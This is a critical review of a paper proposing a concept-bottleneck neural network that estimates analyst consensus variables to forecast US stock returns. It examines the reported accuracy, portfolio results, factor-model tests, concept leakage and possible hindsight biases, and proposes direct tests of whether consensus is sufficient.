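Each month the network receives 114 traits of each company, such as its size, past returns and accounting ratios. It also receives 32 numbers that summarise the state of the economy. These come from an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress 123 macroeconomic series into those numbers and then rebuild the series from them.

The main network turns these inputs into nine numbers, each an estimate of one analyst variable. A linear layer then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results to forecast the share's excess return. With $X$ for the company's traits and $z$ for the macroeconomic summary,

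$$\hat C = f(X, z), \qquad \hat R = a + \sum_{k=1}^{9} b_k \hat C_k .$$

Actual analyst data are never inputs. They are targets in training, which minimises

$$\text{average of }(R - \hat R)^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{9} \text{average of }(C_k - \hat C_k)^2 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises errors in matching the analysts' consensus. Suppose a small change to the network reduces the average squared error in returns from 0.200 to 0.190, but increases the nine consensus errors by 0.020 in total. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss falls by $0.010 - 0.3 \times 0.020 = 0.004$, so training favours the change. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss rises by 0.010, so training avoids it. With $\lambda = 0$, the nine numbers have no connection to analysts, and the network is an ordinary return predictor.

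The data cover 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023. Kim, Jeong and Jang first train the model on data from 1994–2010, use 2011 and 2012 to decide when to stop training, and make forecasts in each month of 2013. They then extend the training period by a year and repeat the process until they have made forecasts in every month up to December 2022. The annual returns they forecast end between 2014 and 2023.

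The next table shows how much of the variation in each analyst variable the network reproduces in these test years. The last column shows results for the network when it is trained only on the analyst data, without returns.

| Analyst variable | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 1$ | Analyst data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings per share | 51.0% | 71.4% | 82.4% |
| Dispersion of earnings forecasts | 27.3% | 39.1% | 48.4% |
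| Analyst optimism | 25.0% | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| Company value implied by forecasts | 22.2% | 35.5% | 46.4% |
| Cumulative earnings forecast revisions | 9.8% | 16.2% | 23.2% |
| Long-term against short-term forecasts | 5.9% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| Latest earnings forecast revision | 3.2% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Change in forecast, combined with accruals | 2.9% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Change in recommendation | −0.3% | −0.2% | 0.0% |
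| Average | 16.3% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

The high figure for forecast earnings per share is to be expected, because the inputs include the share price and the ratio of earnings to price, whose product is past earnings per share. The network is much worse at reproducing changes in analysts' views, although forecast revisions are among the better-documented predictors of returns.

### More accurate forecasts and higher returns

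Tying the network to analyst data improves its annual return forecasts at every value of $\lambda$ the paper reports, with the largest improvement at 0.3. The portfolios in the table buy the 10% of shares with the highest predicted annual returns and short the 10% with the lowest. They are weighted by market value and rebalanced monthly. The Sharpe ratios are annualised.

| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
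|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample R² for annual returns | 7.63% | 10.46% | 9.37% |
| Average monthly log return | 1.53% | 2.20% | 2.23% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Sharpe ratio after trading costs of 0.75% | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Worst monthly loss | 9.9% | 12.8% | 18.9% |
| Monthly turnover | 58% | 61% | 61% |

An R² of 10% for annual returns on individual shares looks remarkable, but it depends on the benchmark. The paper compares its forecasts with a forecast of zero:

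$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (R - \hat R)^2}{\sum R^2}.$$

Shares usually earn more than Treasury bills, so forecasting the same positive return for every company would also give a positive R². For example, if annual excess returns average 10% with a standard deviation of 45%, always forecasting 10% gives an R² of $0.10^2/(0.10^2 + 0.45^2) = 4.7\%$. Comparing R² across values of $\lambda$ is more informative, because the benchmark is the same for all of them.

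The portfolios show that the model can also rank companies. Turnover is near 60% a month, so trading costs matter, but the portfolio with $\lambda = 0.3$ still returns an average of 1.74% a month after costs of 0.75% of the value traded. With only ten years of monthly data, the Sharpe ratios have standard errors of about 0.3, so luck could explain part of the increase from 1.10 to 1.44. But the portfolios probably share many holdings, which would make the difference between their ratios less uncertain than either ratio alone.

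Most of the improvement comes from the shares that the investor sells short. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the average monthly return on the bottom tenth falls from −0.36% to −0.96%, while the return on the top tenth rises only from 1.28% to 1.34%. The cost calculation includes trading costs but not the cost of borrowing shares, which can be high for the shares that investors most want to short.

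Hindsight may also inflate the results. Kim, Jeong and Jang keep only companies with a complete set of analyst variables over a sufficiently long history, and an investor in 2013 could not have known which companies analysts would continue to cover. Seven of the 114 traits come from research published between 2014 and 2016, after the first test forecasts. The returns used to decide when to stop training also seem to overlap with the test period, because the annual return that follows December 2012 ends in December 2013 and Kim, Jeong and Jang mention no gap between the two periods. These problems affect every value of $\lambda$, so they cast more doubt on the size of the returns than on the benefit from adding analyst data.

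Kim, Jeong and Jang also argue that the model removes analysts' optimism. They sort companies into five groups by estimated earnings per share and compare shares with high and low predicted returns within each group. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the gap in returns is 2.55% a month in the group with the lowest estimated earnings and 0.64% in the group with the highest. They read low earnings forecasts as pessimism and conclude that the model works best where optimism distorts forecasts least. But a forecast of 50 cents a share can be very optimistic for a company with a $5 share price. Companies with low earnings per share may also be smaller and more volatile, which would widen the gap for any signal that predicts returns.

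### Whether the alpha is a reward for belief-driven risk

The paper's claim about belief-driven risk rests on factor models failing to explain the portfolios' returns. Kim, Jeong and Jang sort shares into ten portfolios by predicted return and apply the GRS test, which Gibbons, Ross and Shanken introduced in 1989 to check whether a group of alphas could all be zero. Its statistic is

$$F = \frac{T-N-K}{N} \cdot \frac{S_1^2 - S_0^2}{1 + S_0^2},$$

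where $T$ is the number of months, $N$ the number of portfolios and $K$ the number of factors. $S_0$ is the highest monthly Sharpe ratio that an investor could have earned by combining the factors, and $S_1$ is the highest with the ten portfolios added. If the factors explain the portfolios' returns, adding the portfolios should hardly help.

The largest factor model includes market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum factors. At $\lambda = 0$, $F$ is 1.84, which chance could explain (p = 0.07). $F$ is 4.28 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 3.83 at $\lambda = 1$, both far too high for chance to explain. So the constrained model's forecasts produce returns that the six factors do not explain.

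That is evidence of alpha but does not identify its cause. The GRS test does not show whether the shares move together when investors' expectations change, or whether investors earn a premium for bearing that risk.

The alphas also look odd. At $\lambda = 0$, nine of the ten portfolios earned less than the S&P 500, although together they hold every company in the sample. This could happen if the top portfolio contained a very large share of total market value. Sorting shares by each of the nine estimated consensus variables instead gives average absolute alphas of 0.42% to 0.69% a month across all variables and factor models. The text describes errors of a few basis points, but these are 42 to 69 basis points. If something about the sample lowers the returns of most portfolios, factor models will fail to explain them whatever investors believe.

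A further test reverses the roles by turning each of the nine estimated variables into a long-short portfolio and using the portfolios as factors to explain the returns on standard groups of shares. The table shows the average absolute alpha per month, so smaller numbers are better.

| Shares grouped by | Nine consensus factors, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Nine consensus factors, $\lambda = 1$ | Market factor alone | Six-factor model |
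|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and book-to-market ratio | 0.74% | 1.02% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Size and momentum | 0.73% | 1.04% | 0.28% | 0.10% |
| Industry | 0.66% | 0.92% | 0.23% | 0.26% |

The nine factors do much worse than the market factor alone. One likely reason is that all are long-short portfolios, so they largely cancel out the general rise in share prices that lifted every group. The authors say their factors are meant to complement the usual ones, so a fairer test would add them to the market factor and see whether the errors shrink. The current test provides no support for a new source of risk.

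### How a concept layer can leak

The CB-APM adapts the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020. Such a model first predicts concepts that people understand and then uses only those concepts to reach its answer. A model that identifies birds might first estimate whether the wings are yellow and the beak is curved, and then name the species. Most research on these models concerns classification, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that the design extends easily to continuous concepts and numerical targets, which the CB-APM uses.

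A concept score can contain more information than the concept itself. Suppose two species both have yellow wings, but the model gives one a "yellow wings" score of 0.91 and the other 0.93. The next layer can use this small difference to distinguish the species. A person reading the scores would think the model had used wing colour, which is the same for both birds.

Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes it as a concept layer passing on information about the target that the true concept labels lack. With $I$ for the amount of information that one variable contains about another, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses leakage about a target $Y$ as

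$$I(\hat C_k; Y) > I(C_k; Y).$$

In the CB-APM, $Y$ is the share's return. The layer leaks if an estimated analyst variable contains more information about returns than the real variable does.

Accurate concept estimates do not rule this out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a representation that keeps all the information about a concept from one that contains only information about that concept. The consensus penalty in the CB-APM directly encourages the first property, but it discourages extra information only when that information makes the estimates less accurate.

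Restricting a model to yes-or-no concepts would remove the decimal places, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage occurs even then. The way the model learns also matters. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Koh and colleagues described three methods:

- In independent training, the final layer learns from the true concepts, separately from the part that estimates them.
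- In sequential training, the model first learns to estimate the concepts, and the final layer then learns from those estimates.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, so errors in the final answer also change the concept estimates.

The CB-APM uses joint training. The CB-APM paper argues that separate training often misses the connections between consensus and returns. But with joint training, the network can also improve its return predictions by encoding extra return information in its consensus estimates.

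The network's estimate of analysts' recommendation changes can carry an unrelated signal with little loss of accuracy. The network cannot predict these changes, so its best estimate is almost the same number for every company. Suppose the actual changes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the network adds an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 0.023 to its estimate. This lowers the R² for recommendation changes by only about 0.16 percentage points. If the linear layer gives the estimate a weight of 4, the signal moves annual return forecasts by a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

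Something like this seems to have happened. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimated recommendation changes have an R² of −0.16%, which means they match the real ones slightly worse than a constant would. Yet when Kim, Jeong and Jang regress annual returns on all nine estimates, the coefficient on estimated recommendation changes has a t-statistic of −6.67. The estimate therefore helps explain returns through something other than analysts' actual recommendation changes.

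### Real consensus against the network's version

The same regressions allow a more general check. The network calculates $\hat C$ from information available today. If the real consensus $C$ is sufficient, the best forecast from $\hat C$ therefore cannot explain more of the variation in returns than the best forecast from $C$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(E[R \mid \hat C]\right) \le \mathrm{Var}\left(E[R \mid C]\right).$$

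The regressions give the opposite result. In-sample, the nine real analyst variables explain 0.40% of the variation in annual returns, while the network's estimates of them explain 8.35%.

Kim, Jeong and Jang interpret the gap as the network filtering noise and bias out of the analysts' views. Research on conditional bias suggests that such filtering could help. But if filtering with company traits improves the forecast, the published consensus is not sufficient, because those traits contain information it lacks.

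One better defence is that the real consensus might predict returns in a non-linear way that a linear regression misses, although the CB-APM itself assumes a linear relationship. Another is that the comparison may be unfair to the analysts. The paper delays annual data by six months to avoid look-ahead bias, and it treats analyst variables as annual. The real consensus in the regression therefore seems to be six months old, while the network's estimates draw on traits that change every month, such as recent returns. The network also learned its estimates partly by fitting returns, which can inflate an in-sample result, but overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the gap because the model's forecasts also work in the test years.

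The version trained only on analyst data could be more informative. Its estimates are not fitted to returns, so their ability to predict returns would show how much of the model's success comes from consensus. The paper reports how well this version reproduces each analyst variable but not how well it predicts returns. According to a footnote, the next version of the paper will include further work on joint training.

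The authors argue that the consensus estimates have nearly converged by $\lambda = 1$, so a larger weight would change little. In the annual model, though, the average R² for the analyst variables is 24.2% at $\lambda = 1$ and 30.3% with analyst data alone. It is only 16.3% at $\lambda = 0.3$, where annual return forecasts are most accurate, so the model predicts returns best when its consensus estimates are much less accurate than they could be.

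### Dependence on macroeconomic data and the forecast horizon

The model's return forecasts depend heavily on the 32 macroeconomic numbers. When Kim, Jeong and Jang replace these numbers with the original macroeconomic series, the R² for annual returns declines as $\lambda$ increases and is negative at moderate and high values of $\lambda$. Return forecasts also become much worse when they produce the 32 numbers with a standard linear method instead of the autoencoder. In both cases, the consensus estimates stay about as accurate.

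The paper concludes that the summary enriches the consensus layer with information about the economy. But if the summary improves return forecasts without bringing the layer's estimates closer to the actual consensus, the layer is passing along information about the economy that isn't part of the consensus.

The authors' data preparation makes some leakage almost unavoidable. Each month they rank companies on every analyst variable and convert the ranks to a scale from −1 to 1, so the average across companies is always about zero. Real consensus data in this form cannot show that analysts have become more optimistic about the whole market, and a linear layer that used these data would predict nearly the same average return every month. To forecast a good or bad year for shares in general, the network has to raise or lower its estimates of the analyst variables for many companies at once,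 whereas real ranks cannot all rise or fall together.

The network also has little data from which to learn such forecasts. The first training period contains 204 months but only 17 separate years, and the network's inputs include a summary of the macroeconomy in 32 numbers for each month. The authors chose 32 because it gave the best out-of-sample results, so the test data influenced the model's design. Their comparison of summary sizes also lists an R² of 4.34% for annual returns at $\lambda = 0$, while the main results give 7.63%. The lower figure is identical to their baseline for six-month returns, so the table may contain a copying error or use another horizon. Until the authors resolve this, the comparison is weak evidence about how much the size of the summary matters.

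The benefit from analyst data also depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. The next table shows the R² for returns at each horizon.

| Horizon | $\lambda = 0$ | Best result with $\lambda > 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.72% | 0.41% | −0.03% |
| Three months | 3.37% | 4.01% | 3.95% |
| Six months | 4.34% | 6.91% | 5.95% |
| One year | 7.63% | 10.46% | 9.37% |

At one month, every positive value of $\lambda$ makes the forecasts worse. Kim, Jeong and Jang attribute this to analysts' views reflecting slow-moving fundamentals, while short-term returns contain a lot of passing noise. This reasonably explains why analyst data help more at long horizons, but a sufficient statistic would not make monthly forecasts worse. Forecast revisions contain short-term information, but the network reproduces little of it.

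The same $\lambda$ constrains the model more tightly at shorter horizons, because monthly returns and their squared errors are smaller than annual ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average R² for the analyst variables is 19.1% in the monthly model and 7.3% in the annual one. A much smaller $\lambda$ might produce a benefit at one month, but the paper reports no results for values between 0 and 0.1.

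### The case for the constraint

Kim, Jeong and Jang have a good practical argument for their design even if the consensus is not sufficient. Annual returns are mostly unpredictable, and a flexible network with more than a hundred inputs can easily fit chance patterns. Analysts' forecasts are easier to learn. Analysts also have professional reasons to notice what matters, so a trait that helps explain their views is more likely to be economically important than one that happened to precede high returns in the training data. Training the network on both tasks should therefore make it less likely to fit chance patterns.

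The results fit this argument at horizons of six months and a year, where the constrained network outperforms the unconstrained one at every reported value of $\lambda$ above zero. The benefit remains after accounting for the paper's estimates of trading costs. Like other forms of regularisation, the constraint can improve forecasts even if it isn't true.

However, the analyst data may help partly by making up for training settings that suit the unconstrained network badly. In the annual model, a higher $\lambda$ reduces the error in return forecasts even in the training data, which the authors call an "interpretability-accuracy amplification effect". But training with $\lambda = 0$ aims only to minimise that error, so if it fully succeeded, no other value of $\lambda$ could do better. The unconstrained network must therefore have fallen short of its best fit. That can be deliberate, because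 stopping early and switching off random units during training both help to prevent overfitting.

The paper uses one group of settings instead of searching for the best ones for each $\lambda$, so a better-tuned network without analyst data might close some of the gap. It would also help to test other targets, such as companies' future sales or volatility. If learning to predict these improved return forecasts just as much, the benefit would come from having a second task and would reveal little about analysts.

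The other argument for the design is that it is interpretable. The final layer is a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each of the nine estimates contributes to a forecast. But these contributions explain the forecast only if the estimates are labelled accurately. The estimate labelled "changes in recommendations" is almost unrelated to recommendations, so the label would mislead a fund manager trying to understand why a share's predicted return had fallen.

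### A direct test of sufficiency

A researcher could test sufficiency directly by giving company traits a second route to the return forecast. The first model would use only the real analyst data, and the second would add a bypass $q$ that uses the traits and macroeconomic data:

$$\hat R_1 = g(C), \qquad \hat R_2 = g(C) + q(X, z).$$

If the consensus is sufficient, the bypass cannot improve forecasts in new data. The function $g$ should be flexible, because otherwise the bypass could improve forecasts just by capturing a non-linear effect of the consensus that $g$ misses.

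AI researchers already build models with such bypasses, usually to recover accuracy lost by predicting from the concepts alone. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes designs that send the missing information through an extra layer or a side channel, and notes that this information is hard to interpret. That matters less in a test of sufficiency, which only needs to establish whether the bypass improves the predictions.

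The test should ideally use real consensus data for $C$, taking the latest figures an investor could have had at the time. It should not use the CB-APM's jointly trained estimates instead, because they may already contain the useful information in the traits. The bypass would then add nothing, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that consensus is sufficient. Estimates from a network trained only on analyst data would be safer, but they leave out anything analysts know that cannot be inferred from the traits.

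If the bypass is too flexible, it will fit noise and make forecasts worse, even if the traits contain useful information. The researcher could penalise its complexity and choose the penalty using separate validation data, leaving a gap of a year before the test period so that no annual returns overlap. Even then, a failure to improve forecasts would show only that this bypass extracted nothing useful from these traits. An improvement would be more conclusive, and the evidence on price momentum makes one likely.

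Shuffling is an easier way to check the existing model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how accurate a model remains when its concepts are shuffled, because a model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. For the CB-APM, a researcher could randomly reassign the analyst data among companies each month and retrain the network. If it still predicted annual returns with an R² near 10%, the real analyst data could not be the reason for its success.

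A standard leakage score would be a useful addition but could mislead on its own. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more the estimated concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scores 0.052, while a design called ECBM scores 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A version of the CB-APM with a bypass could score as low if all the return information went through the bypass, so the researcher would also have to check how much the consensus estimates contribute to the forecast.
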